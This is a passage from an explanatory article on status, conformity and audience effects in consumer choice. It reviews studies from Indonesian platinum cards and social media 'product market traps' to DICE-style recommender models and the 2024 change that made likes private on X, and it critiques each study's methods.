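Records of where customers used their cards are more informative. Bursztyn and colleagues analysed the transactions of 2,492 customers and counted those in restaurants, bars, clubs and similar places as visible, since friends or colleagues were likely to be present. They compared customers on either side of the line between gold and platinum, and also customers with different credit limits but the same card:

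| Card | Credit limit (rupiah) | Customers | Visible share of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 20 million | 737 | 11% |
| Gold | 30 million | 552 | 11% |
| Platinum | 40 million | 1,094 | 18% |
| Platinum | 50 million | 109 | 19% |

The visible share jumps where the card changes colour and barely moves where only the limit changes. Online purchases, which nobody watches, show no such jump. When Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 362 of the customers, those with platinum cards reported hardly any more restaurant meals than the others. They seem to have eaten out as often but paid with a different card. A recommender trained on these transactions might wrongly predict that platinum customers are fonder of eating out and show them more restaurants. The platinum card gave no restaurant discounts, and 48% of its holders owned another card with cash-back rewards, so some of them were probably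 giving up money to use it.

The bank did not assign these cards at random. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people who care more about status may have been more likely to get a platinum card, so the jump doesn't prove that owning the card changed anyone's behaviour. Either way, the jump fits a wish to be seen with the card. A model builder could use the place of purchase as a rough indicator of the audience, but would need data on the customer's spending with other cards and cash to distinguish a taste for restaurants from a taste for showing the card there.

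### A proud memory and an Armani voucher

Status goods may also affect how buyers see themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by raising people's self-esteem before they chose. A telephone version with 167 of the bank's customers was too small to estimate the effect precisely, but demand was again higher for the platinum card than for the benefits alone (*p* = 0.024).

They then recruited 405 people through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some, chosen at random, wrote about an event that had made them proud, and the others summarised the last film they had seen. Everyone then chose between a $500 gift certificate for Old Navy, an ordinary clothing chain, and one for Armani worth between $400 and $600. A lottery gave the choices real stakes. With both certificates at $500, 30% of the film group chose Armani, compared with 22% of the proud group. With Armani at $400,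 the figures were 15% and 7%.

Bursztyn and colleagues infer that self-esteem and social image are substitutes, so people who feel better about themselves have less need to impress others. Across all five Armani values, the effect's *p*-value was 0.033 on one summary measure and 0.068 on a joint test. The writing task raised measured self-esteem by only 0.17 standard deviations, and it may have worked through something else, such as self-control. Armani clothes also differ from Old Navy clothes in quality, a problem the card experiment avoided.

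In the film group, people with higher self-esteem were no less likely to choose Armani. A model trained on their choices and each person's self-esteem score would have found no relationship between the two. If the experimental effect is real, other differences between people were hiding it, and the symbolic term can change with how a person feels that day, even when the item and audience stay the same.

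### Choices that people wish they didn't face

When the bank lowered its income threshold, existing platinum customers lost some of their card's distinction through no choice of their own. Economists call this a positional externality, which occurs when one person's consumption harms others by lowering their relative standing. People may therefore buy something because others have it, even while wishing nobody had it.

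Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, set out how this can happen. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using a product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what she gets from not using it. Set her utility to zero when nobody uses it. At price *p*, the benefit of using it herself, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, is her individual consumer surplus:

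$$\text{ICS} = u(1,X) - p - u(0,X)$$

Her product market surplus compares using it with a world in which the product doesn't exist:

$$\text{PMS} = u(1,X) - p$$

She is in a product market trap if the first is positive and the second is negative. This requires *u*(0, *X*) to be negative, meaning that other people's use makes life worse for people who don't use the product.

A free platform might give a user −1 if she stays and −3 if she is the only one to leave. Staying is better by 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 0.88 probability that she stays. A model that predicts 0.88 is right, even though she would be better off if the platform did not exist. Another user gets 5 from staying and 3 from leaving. He is glad the platform exists, but the model also predicts 0.88 for him because staying is again better by 2.

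Better data on the audience would not remove this difficulty. A model that observed users with many different shares of peers on the platform could learn how the value of staying relative to leaving depends on *X*. But each user chooses only whether she herself stays, which doesn't reveal whether she would prefer a different *X*. Even a model that separated functional from symbolic value perfectly could therefore miss the trap. Relying on its scores could also reward the wrong changes. If the platform made leaving more painful, lowering its value from −3 to −4, the probability of staying would rise to 0.95 even though the platform was no more pleasant to use. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that firms have an incentive to do this. They suggest that Apple's green message bubbles, which mark texts from people without iPhones, may raise demand for iPhones by stigmatizing people who don't have one.

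### Leaving alone and leaving together

To measure the two surpluses, Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students about giving up TikTok, Instagram or navigation apps for four weeks. First, they asked how much they would have to pay a student to leave while everyone else stayed. A computer would draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was at least as much as she had asked for. Exaggerating could not raise the offer, but it could lose her one she would have been glad to take.

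Next, the students considered a larger study in which the researchers would ask every participating student at their university to leave in return for payment, and said how much they would need to be paid to leave in that case. Finally, each student imagined choosing for all the participants, including herself. She could keep things as they were or have everyone leave together, with the others receiving just enough money to make up for it. Students who wanted everyone to leave then said how much money they would forgo to make it happen.

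| Average among users | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) | Navigation apps (272 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment needed to leave when peers are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Users who chose for everyone to leave without payment | 60% | 46% | 26% |

A negative payment means that users would pay. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more, $65 on average. The evidence of a trap on Instagram is weaker. The spread of answers in Bursztyn and colleagues' appendix implies a standard error of about $7 for the −$6 average, so the true average could easily be zero or positive, and the median user valued Instagram's existence at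 $10. The trap there affects a large minority of users rather than the average user.

The second and third rows of the table are compatible because they compare different things. Users would pay for everyone to leave, but would still want nearly $40 to leave once their peers had been asked to. In the second row, the peers are already leaving and the student decides whether to join them. Being one of the few who remain may be attractive, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students would enjoy the status of having access to trends that others had lost. In that case, an agreement to leave would be fragile, because each person would be tempted back. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) use the findings to support proposals to regulate or tax social media.

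Status explains only part of why people stay on these platforms. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave reasons for staying that the researchers classified as fear of missing out. This category covers being out of touch with friends as well as looking unfashionable. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction. The dollar amounts therefore measure the loss from being left out for any reason, not the symbolic value of an account.

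### Objections to the trap

The mass departure never took place. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording "may come close to the boundary of deception", but say they saw no other practical way to give the answers real stakes. On average, students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching the target at 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram's existence at −$19, compared with $4 for the rest (*p* = 0.05). If disbelief had produced the negative values, we would expect the more doubtful students to have given the lower valuations.

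Students may also have wanted everyone to leave because they dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. The navigation apps were meant to test this, since few people feel excluded for not having a map. The apps' average value stayed positive but fell by $32 when the question changed from leaving alone to leaving together, while Instagram's fell by $53. The $21 difference is specific to Instagram, so it is a more cautious estimate of the effect of fear of exclusion and similar pressures. The earlier TikTok study had no such comparison.

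Another difficulty is that students could express a negative value only when asked about everyone leaving. Nobody would pay to close an account they can close for free, so answers about leaving alone could not go below zero. Bursztyn and colleagues checked how much this could matter by assigning −$210 to every student who had asked for nothing. The average payment needed to leave alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

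Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a study that might ask them to deactivate their accounts, and those who refused probably valued their accounts more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

These last figures come from a hypothetical question, and its results don't always match the choices about money. When the researchers asked users in the final samples whether they would prefer a world without their platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. When money was at stake, more TikTok users than Instagram users wanted everyone to leave their platform. Bursztyn and colleagues stress that the two kinds of answer are correlated across individuals, but the form of the question changed which platform looked worse. The questions also differ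 in scope, since one is about a world without the platform and the other is about four weeks without it at one university.

The extension to status goods rests entirely on hypothetical questions. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans and found that 44% of those who owned a luxury brand would prefer to live in a world without it, as would 69% of those who owned none. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. In an interview for Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023), one of the researchers suggested that people may buy luxury brands because going without them lowers their status. But respondents did not have to give up any goods or money, and an owner might wish a brand didn't exist simply because it is expensive. Bursztyn and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. A shop's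 sales records would not distinguish the 44% from the other owners, because they would show a purchase for both.

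## A recommender that separates interest from conformity

The Indonesian bank could isolate the appeal of a platinum card because it controlled what the card looked like. A film or music service usually has only a log of what people chose, so some researchers have tried to separate interest from conformity using that log alone. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, introduced one such method, DICE, which they believed was the first of its kind.

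The DICE paper gives the example of two people who buy the same bicycle. A keen cyclist wants it for its tyre size and speed, while an office worker buys it only because it has sold well. An ordinary recommender treats the two purchases alike. DICE is meant to attribute the first to interest, meaning a liking for the item's own characteristics, and the second to conformity.

### Splitting one score into two

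DICE gives each user *u* and each item *i* two vectors, one for interest and one for conformity. It takes the dot product of each pair and adds the results:

$$s_{ui} = \langle u^{\text{int}}, i^{\text{int}} \rangle + \langle u^{\text{con}}, i^{\text{con}} \rangle$$

This has the same form as the two-term utility and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the same problem of infinitely many solutions. They respond by assuming that conformity rises with an item's popularity, which they measure by its number of interactions.

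With that assumption, they can use what statisticians call the colliding effect. If either of two independent causes can produce a result, and the result has occurred, learning that one cause was absent makes the other more likely. Suppose a user is interested in half of all items, feels pulled by the crowd towards an independently chosen half, and clicks whenever either or both apply. The user is then interested in two-thirds of all the items they click, but in every clicked item that the crowd didn't pull them towards.

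Suppose Ana picks a little-known documentary over a superhero film that half the site has watched. If the crowd's pull is 2 for the superhero film and 0.5 for the documentary, her interest in the documentary must exceed her interest in the superhero film by more than 1.5, or she would have picked the superhero film. If she had picked the superhero film, the choice would have given DICE no evidence about her interest, since the crowd's pull alone could explain it.

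This reasoning shows which film Ana finds more interesting but not by how much. The documentary would have a total lead of 0.5 if it led by 2 on interest and trailed by 1.5 on conformity, or if it led by 5 and trailed by 4.5. The popularity assumption rules out some ways of dividing the score but leaves infinitely many.

### Training and results

For each item a user chose, the training program draws others that the user did not choose and that are much more or much less popular. The required gap in popularity starts wide, so that the assumption is most likely to hold, and shrinks by a tenth after each pass through the data. The program then trains the vectors on four tasks at once:

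| Task | Pairs it uses | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | All | A higher total score for the chosen item |
| Interest | Those where the chosen item is less popular | A higher interest score for the chosen item |
| Conformity | All | A higher conformity score for the more popular item |
| Discrepancy | None (it compares the two sets of vectors) | Interest and conformity vectors that differ from each other |

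The first three tasks use the same pairwise formula as Bradley-Terry. The click task has the largest weight, and the interest and conformity tasks start at a tenth of that weight.

Zheng and colleagues tested DICE on two collections of film ratings, MovieLens and Netflix, with 1.4 million and 2.2 million interactions. To make popular films less dominant in the test set than in training, they sampled test records with a probability that fell as a film's popularity rose. They also included a tenth of all the records, sampled the same way, in the training data.

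The researchers added DICE to two standard recommenders, one that uses plain dot products and one that uses a neural network on the graph of users and items. The table shows recall, the average share of a user's held-out films that appeared among 20 recommendations. Most of the rival methods give popular items less weight in training.

| Data and underlying recommender | No correction | Best rival correction | DICE |
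|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, dot products | 12.9% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| MovieLens, graph network | 13.8% | 14.8% | 18.1% |
| Netflix, dot products | 11.2% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Netflix, graph network | 10.3% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

DICE was the most accurate in every case, and it also beat the other models when Zheng and colleagues left the resampled records out of training. These results show that it predicts well when the mix of popular and obscure films changes, but they are much weaker evidence that it separated people's reasons for choosing.

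Resampling the test set changed how often each film appeared but not anyone's motives, since the ratings came from the same people in the same circumstances. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless describe the altered test set as an intervention on conformity. The data also record ratings rather than clicks, and Zheng and colleagues counted only five-star ratings as choices. Someone who watched a blockbuster because all her friends had, and gave it three stars, would therefore count as not having chosen it.

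The paper's checks also suggest that DICE's accuracy doesn't depend on having measured conformity. Removing the conformity task barely reduced it. But drawing the comparison films at random, without regard to popularity, cut DICE's recall on MovieLens with dot products from 16.3% to 12.7%, slightly below that of the recommender with no correction. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the choice of comparison films.

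Zheng and colleagues report that recommendations based on the conformity vectors alone overlap heavily with a list of the most popular films, while those based on the interest vectors alone hardly overlap with it. They present this as evidence that the conformity vectors capture conformity. But the conformity task had trained the conformity vectors to score popular films higher, so the overlap would appear even if every viewer had chosen purely out of interest.

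### One crowd for everyone

The conformity task rewards the model for scoring the more popular item higher, whichever item the user picked. It therefore pushes the model to represent every user as liking popularity, though the strength can vary. Leibenstein's snob doesn't fit, because DICE treats his choice of an item for its rarity as evidence of interest.

Divergence from a particular group is harder still to represent. A simple way to write the symbolic value of an item *x* is

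$$s(x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(g \mid x)$$

where *P*(*g* | *x*) is the probability, in an observer's mind, that someone with *x* belongs to group *g*. The weight *w* is how much the chooser wants people to take her for a member of that group, and it is negative for a group she wants to be told apart from.

Suppose a college shop sells a red cap and a blue cap that differ only in colour. Each has 500 owners. Theatre students own 450 of the red caps and rowers own 50, while the numbers are reversed for the blue caps. Ines wants to look like a theatre student (*w* = 2) and not like a rower (*w* = −2). If observers know who wears what, the red cap is worth 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 to her, and the blue cap is worth −1.6. Tom has the opposite weights, so the red cap is worth −1.6 to him and the blue cap is worth 1.6.

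DICE's only social input is the number of owners, which is 500 for both caps. It can still learn to recommend red caps to Ines, because people who buy the same things she does also buy red caps. But the conformity task favours neither cap, so DICE would probably store this pattern in the interest vectors and label a wholly symbolic choice as interest.

Next, 400 more rowers buy the red cap. It now has 900 owners, half of them rowers, so its symbolic value is zero for both students, down 1.6 for Ines and up 1.6 for Tom. Retraining DICE on the new total would raise the red cap's conformity score for both of them, which is the wrong direction for Ines, as it would have been for the students who gave up their wristbands.

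Zheng and colleagues represented conformity with a vector of 64 numbers instead of a single number, so that a user could follow the crowd on some items and ignore it on others. The vector could also represent groups if the training data recorded who owned what and the conformity task used that information, but DICE's task uses a single total for each item.

### Herding without an audience

Popularity is a flawed measure even of following the crowd, because people also choose popular items for their quality or because a website puts them at the top of the page. An experiment can separate these causes by varying whether people see how popular an item is.

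Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look through 100 science stories and recommend the important ones. Only some workers saw how many earlier participants had voted for each story. Hogg and Lerman estimated each story's appeal, and how much attention each position on the page attracted, from a group that saw the stories in random order without vote counts. They could then calculate how many votes a story should get if the counts made no difference.

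Relative to that expectation, stories displaying the highest counts received about twice as many votes as those displaying the lowest. The same ratio was about three for a story's appeal and four for its position, so the effect of the counts was roughly half as large. The estimate for the highest counts is rough because stories with such counts made up only 165 of about 81,000 appearances.

The counts also affected people who had opened the full story. They voted for 66% of the stories they opened when they could see the counts, and 50% when they could not. The increase generally held for individual stories too, so people were not simply opening better ones. Hogg and Lerman call this effect herding.

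This herding probably had little to do with status. The workers earned 12 cents each and had no evident audience to impress. Those who could see the vote counts finished about 20% faster, and the ones who opened any stories opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 when the counts were hidden. Workers who saw the counts seem to have followed other people's votes to save effort. So even a recommender that measured conformity perfectly would not distinguish this kind of copying from the wish to be seen with the right things.

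Hogg and Lerman also point out that a count of strangers' votes differs from a signal from friends, and that a signal's influence can depend on who sends it. DICE cannot make that distinction.

### Friends, rarity and choosing together

Newer methods are more accurate than DICE. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System*, describe one called DCCL, developed mostly by employees of the Chinese video company Kuaishou. On ordinary test sets, where popular items were as common as in training, they found that DICE improved on a plain dot-product recommender by only 1% to 2%, while DCCL improved on it by 22% on Yelp data and 45% on short videos. In a five-day test on Kuaishou's app, videos recommended by DCCL received 42% more likes per showing than those recommended by a rival method.

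DCCL still uses popularity to stand for conformity. Its designers intended choices of popular items to count more towards conformity and choices of obscure items more towards interest. As printed, however, their formula puts the popularity weight inside a logarithm, where it only adds a constant to the training loss and doesn't affect what the model learns. Unless the code differs, popularity affects training only by filtering the comparison items used for conformity. Zhao and colleagues also concede that the method represents interest poorly when people choose popular items because they really like them.

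Some recent work still treats the public as a single group. *BPL* (2025) measures conformity by how closely a user's opinions match public opinion. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) applies a similar idea to recommenders built on language models. It tries to keep the effect of popularity on what a user comes across, and to correct for popularity that influences the model without support from the user's own history. This correction is more careful, but it still measures popularity across all users together.

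*Causal Disentanglement for Regulating Social Influence Bias in Social Recommendation* (2024) uses a social network to divide the vectors into interest and social influence, and learns how much weight to give the social part. That would help with the caps if Ines's friends were theatre students. But a friendship network doesn't show which people someone wants to be told apart from. A missing link between Ines and a rower could mean that she avoids rowers or that they have never met.

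A taste for rarity is easier to add. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) estimates the mix of popular and obscure items in each user's history and aims to match it in her recommendations. If 70% of the songs someone plays are obscure, about 70% of her recommendations should be too. This allows for Leibenstein's snob, but it would not distinguish him from someone who loves Faroese folk music and would be glad if it became famous. Their behaviour would differ only if the music became popular, because the snob would then lose interest in it.

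Users with unusual tastes have the most to gain from such a correction. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) compared users by their interest in popular items across three datasets and two algorithms. Those with the least interest always got the least accurate recommendations and the ones most skewed towards popular items. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) gives an example from the anime site MyAnimeList, where hentai, or pornographic anime, was very popular with these users and unpopular with everyone else, a difference that can't be seen in site-wide totals. But the researchers grouped users by their taste for popular items, so the finding doesn't show whether the users who liked hentai formed a recognisable social group.

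*A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) comes closest to varying the audience. It gives each user one vector based on what she chooses alone and another based on what she chooses in a group, and calls the difference between them "duality". Users who have high duality and interact with a wide range of items in groups count as adaptable, while those with low duality count as constant.

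The two vectors would differ for the buyer who favoured jacket A only in public. They would also differ for a father who watches cartoons with his children and thrillers alone, although he is compromising rather than trying to impress them. To tell these cases apart, a service would need data on choices that people make for themselves while others watch, like those in Berger and Heath's junk food experiment.

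None of these designs includes a term for a group the user wants to avoid resembling. Adding one would require data on which users belong to which groups.

### Guessing income from mustard and phones

What people buy can reveal a good deal about their income, politics and social circle, even though many services don't ask about these. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, measured how much, using annual surveys of 15,000 to 22,000 Americans from 1992 to 2016. Each survey included more than 7,000 yes-or-no questions about products and brands, such as whether the household had used Grey Poupon mustard in the past six months.

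Bertrand and Kamenica compared people in the top and bottom quarters of household income, adjusting for the type of household. They used equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would be right half the time. They trained three machine-learning methods on 70% of the people, combined the methods' predictions, and tested them on the remaining 30%. The combined model guessed the income group correctly 85% to 89% of the time from purchases and possessions, and about 80% of the time from television, films and magazines. It could identify gender almost perfectly from purchases, even without the most revealing items. It could also distinguish liberals from conservatives with 71% accuracy from the television shows they watched in 2009.

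Some single items were surprisingly informative. In 2016, knowing only whether someone owned an iPhone gave the right income group 69.8% of the time, more than any other brand in any year of the survey. With two groups of equal size, the accuracy of such a guess is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(q_{\text{rich}} - q_{\text{poor}})$$

where each *q* is the share of that group who own the item. The figure therefore implies that ownership was about 40 percentage points higher among the rich.

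Overall accuracy hardly changed over the years, but the most revealing items did. The brand that best indicated high income was Kodak film in 1992, membership of the motoring organisation AAA in 2004 and the iPhone in 2016. A recommender that inferred income from purchases would have had to keep learning which purchases indicated it.

The task would be harder for a real service. Bertrand and Kamenica left out the middle half of the income distribution, where people are harder to classify, and no single shop has its customers' answers to thousands of questions about what they own. Some of the differences also reflect budgets. Bertrand and Kamenica note that poorer people presumably lack dishwashers because they can't afford them or have no room for them, not because they prefer washing up by hand.

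Mustard is a better candidate for a cultural difference, since most people can afford it. In 1992, using Grey Poupon correctly identified a person's income group 61.5% of the time. The brand's television advertisements had shown passengers in Rolls-Royces asking one another for it, and hip-hop lyrics later used it as a status symbol. But even with mustard, we can't tell from the purchases whether people bought it for the taste or for the association with wealth.

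### Listeners who follow one another

The other obvious source of group information is a list of whom people follow. Recommenders that use such lists often assume homophily, the tendency of connected people to be alike. *Networked Tastes* (Moscati, Xu and Schedl, 2026) tested this assumption on 17,680 users of the music site Last.fm.

Moscati and colleagues compared users' lists of their 50 most-played artists by dividing the number of artists on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.07 for users with a direct connection and 0.02 for random pairs. They say that 0.07 means about 3.5 artists in common, but two lists of 50 with that score share between six and seven. Either way, connected users mostly listened to different artists. When artists were grouped by genre, similarity was higher, at 0.45 for connected users and 0.21 for random pairs, on a measure where 1 means identical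 profiles.

Even so, the connections hardly improved recommendations. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, a recommender trained on listening data scored 0.1329 without the social network and 0.1326 with it. For users with less mainstream tastes, the score rose from 0.118 to 0.121, which is well within the margin of error, even though these users resembled the people they were connected to more than they resembled the average listener.

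Last.fm may not be a fair test of friendship, because users in the study had fewer than two connections on average and many may never have met the people they followed. Even in a denser network, the cause of any similarity between connected users would be unclear. People may follow others who already share their taste, or they may pick up the taste after following them. Moscati and colleagues leave separating the two to future research.

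### Belonging to a group and wanting to look like it

A model that predicts group membership helps with only one part of the formula for symbolic value. If 90% of the people with red caps are theatre students, the model can estimate *P*(*g* | *x*) as 0.9. But Ines cares about what observers believe, and they may be unsure which group wears red caps, just as many Indonesians were unsure which bank card required a higher income.

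Membership is even weaker evidence of the weights. Two theatre students may have bought the same things and have the same predicted group, yet one may be proud to look like a theatre student and the other tired of it. Their records might differ only after the rowers took up the red cap, when the first student would have a reason to drop it and the second would not. Rowers who want to pass for theatre students have a strong symbolic preference for a group they don't belong to. A membership model trained to classify them as rowers would treat their red caps as misleading evidence.

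If enough people buy something to look like members of a group, owning it becomes a less reliable sign of membership. Suppose that a population is half rich and half poor, and that 70% of rich people and 30% of poor people own a certain phone. Ownership then identifies a person's income group 70% of the time. If another 20% of poor people buy the phone to look rich, accuracy falls to 60%. A designer who measured the phone's symbolic value by how well it predicted income would conclude that it had fallen, even though more people were buying the phone to look rich.

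## Likes on X before and after they became private

Even if a model correctly identified Ines as a theatre student, that would not show whether she wanted to look like one. Her choices would reveal more if they changed when other people could no longer see them. Berger and Heath compared the junk food choices that a small number of students made in public and in private. In June 2024 the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, hid who had liked which posts, which removed most of the audience for likes for all users at once.

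### What X hid

Before X made likes private on 12 June 2024, each profile had a tab listing the posts its owner had liked, and those posts could also appear in the timelines of the owner's followers. After the change, users could see their own likes but not anyone else's. According to X's announcement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *X moves to hide post likes to ‘protect your privacy’*, authors could still see who had liked their posts. Reposts, which share a post with the user's followers, still carried the user's name.

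Haofei Wang, X's head of engineering, explained the change by saying that many people avoided liking "edgy" posts because they feared trolls or wanted to protect their public image (Dawn, 2024). In terms of the two-part utility, he was claiming that a like on such a post had a negative symbolic value. If so, these posts should get more likes once likes are hidden.

Elon Musk, X's owner, soon announced a "massive increase in likes". He shared a chart in which likes reached 22,000 a minute in the hours after the change, up from peaks of around 18,000 in the previous week. Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) reports that many users challenged him in the comments. A few hours of platform-wide totals are weak evidence, because people may have been trying out the new feature or reacting to the day's news.

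### Risky posts, safe posts and reposts

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, looked for a more lasting effect. They chose some accounts whose posts people might be embarrassed to like in public, and others whose posts carried little such risk. They then collected posts from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it:

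| Type of account | Accounts | Posts | Likes (millions) | Likes per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky: politicians | 562 | 66,408 | 44.8 | 675 |
| Risky: political influencers | 66 | 30,444 | 187.3 | 6,152 |
| Risky: creators on OnlyFans, a site known for adult content | 138 | 34,912 | 16.4 | 471 |
| Risky: people on a civil rights group's list of extremists | 30 | 8,520 | 20.3 | 2,384 |
| Safe: singers | 65 | 1,940 | 34.2 | 17,634 |
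| Safe: actors | 48 | 1,323 | 9.3 | 7,021 |
| Safe: gamers | 72 | 2,749 | 7.4 | 2,701 |
| Safe: technology influencers | 64 | 7,408 | 4.2 | 572 |
| All accounts | 1,045 | 153,704 | 324.1 | 2,108 |

Chuai and colleagues used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of privacy from everything else that happened that summer. This method compares the change in one group with the change in another that the policy should have affected less. If, for example, likes per risky post rose from 2,000 to 2,200 (10%) and likes per safe post rose from 3,000 to 3,240 (8%), the estimated effect of privacy would be 1.10/1.08 − 1, or about 1.9%. This estimate is right only if likes on both kinds of post would have changed by the same percentage without the policy.

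The second comparison used only the risky accounts and measured each post's likes relative to its reposts. Reposts stayed public, so making likes private should have raised likes relative to reposts. If a news event or X's ranking algorithm brings a post more readers, likes and reposts should both rise, so the effect of the extra readers largely cancels out.

Neither comparison showed a statistically significant increase in likes on risky posts after likes became private. Relative to likes on safe posts, they rose by an estimated 1% (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.4%). Relative to reposts, they fell by an estimated 1% (−2.5% to 0.5%).

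A few types of account did seem to gain likes in the first comparison, with estimated gains of 6% for the extremists and 13% for left-leaning political influencers. But the estimate was also 11% for actors, whose posts were supposed to be safe to like, and none of the risky groups gained likes relative to reposts. Chuai and colleagues reasonably conclude that these gains came from other differences between the types of account.

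### An equivalence test read the wrong way round

Because a study can miss an increase that did occur, Chuai and colleagues ran an equivalence test to support the stronger claim that there was none. Researchers using this test first decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible, in this case 1% in either direction. A small *p*-value then means that the data are precise enough to reject every larger effect.

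Chuai and colleagues report that each weekly estimate had a *p*-value above 0.05 and take this as evidence of "a true null effect". In a standard equivalence test, however, a *p*-value above 0.05 means that the data have not established equivalence. The confidence interval for the first comparison does not establish it either, because it includes an increase of 3%, three times the size that the researchers had agreed to treat as negligible.

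The second comparison looks more precise, with an upper limit of 0.5%, but it can't reliably rule out an effect of 1% or 2% because likes had also drifted relative to reposts before the change. In two of the earlier weeks, likes relative to reposts differed by 4.4% and 4.6% from their level in the week just before the change. Chuai and colleagues also used HonestDiD, a method that allows for this kind of drift, and again found no significant effect. This makes a false alarm less likely, but allowing for drift also widens the intervals, so a small effect is no easier to exclude.

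### What users said they would do

Chuai and colleagues also surveyed 203 American users of X. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to like posts on various topics, first imagining that their likes were public and then that they were private (visible only to themselves and the post's author). Across six controversial topics, including abortion, gun control and transgender rights, the average rating rose from 37.8 to 42.0. Across three safer topics (art, charities working to end hunger, and pop culture), it rose from 53.9 to 55.4.

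The paper describes the increases on controversial topics as significant within individuals but too small to appear in the group averages. This can't be right, because the average of the individual changes equals the change in the average. For abortion, both are 4.8 points. The researchers were misled by the overlap between the confidence intervals for the public and private averages. Checking for overlap is the wrong test when the same people answered both questions.

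The survey shows a relative increase for the group of about 11% on controversial topics and 3% on safe ones, a gap of about 8%. If people had fully acted on these answers, likes on risky posts should have risen by more than 4.4%, the upper limit in the first comparison.

Chuai and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between intentions and behaviour, citing research in which people acted on about half of their intentions. Ignorance of the change may explain as much of the difference, since 47% of participants first learned from the survey itself that likes were private. If about half of users knew, and half of those acted on their intentions, the 8% would shrink to about 2%, which is well within the interval. This calculation is rough, because a rating of 40 out of 100 is not a 40% chance of liking a post, but it shows that the survey and the platform data may not conflict.

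Chuai and colleagues doubt that ignorance of the change was the whole explanation, because participants who had learned of it from news or posts answered the questionnaire similarly to the rest. But the questionnaire described private likes to everyone, so similar answers don't show that people who thought their likes were public had behaved as if their likes were private.

The largest shift was for an account posting adult content, whose average rating rose 78%, from 12.9 to 22.9. Even a quarter of that rise would be 19%, but the OnlyFans creators had no detectable increase in likes. Participants may have overstated how much they would change their behaviour. Or people who wanted to like such posts may already have done so from a second account under another name, a possibility Chuai and colleagues raise about controversial content in general. Those people would have had little reason to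 change their behaviour when X hid everyone's likes.

### Why the totals hardly moved

The simplest reading is that likes carried little symbolic weight even when they were public. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts may like one without thinking about who might see that on their profile. If so, a recommender could treat public likes as reasonable evidence of interest. The data support a modest version of this reading, since they make it unlikely that the change raised likes on risky posts by as much as 10%. An increase of that size could have occurred if fear for their reputations had been holding many users back and they had known that their likes were now private.

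A delayed effect is a less convincing explanation. Chuai and colleagues repeated the first comparison with posts from weeks 16 to 19 after the change and estimated an effect of −0.6%, with an interval from −3.8% to 2.7%. Those weeks were shortly before the American presidential election of November 2024, which makes politicians and singers harder to compare. But an election should, if anything, bring political posts more likes, so it probably did not hide a delayed increase. Habit is harder to rule out, because people who hadn't heard about the change after four weeks may still not have heard about it after four months.

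After the change, authors could still see who liked their posts. The study can't show whether this mattered, because X never varied it. A singer whose posts get 17,000 likes each will hardly notice one more name, but a colleague who posts a photograph of her new house may be the only person whose opinion the liker cares about. Because the study covered prominent accounts, it provides little evidence about likes between acquaintances, where the person whose opinion matters most to the liker could still see the like.

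The data also can't exclude opposite shifts by different users. Suppose a senator's post gets 1,000 likes while likes are public. Once likes become private, 60 party activists stop liking her posts because their friends won't see it, and 60 civil servants who agree with her start liking them because their colleagues won't see it either. The symbolic value of a like was positive for the activists and negative for the civil servants. The total is still 1,000, so both comparisons would correctly show no change, but a recommender relying on the earlier likes would be wrong about 120 of the 1,060 people involved.

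The survey offers weak evidence that people differ in this way. Participants with household incomes of at least $70,000 raised their ratings of controversial topics by 5.8 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for the rest. To see whether real likes shifted in opposite directions, researchers would need to know who liked what. Anyone could look up a user's likes before June 2024, but X is now the only organisation with the records.

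### What Twitter's ranking amplified

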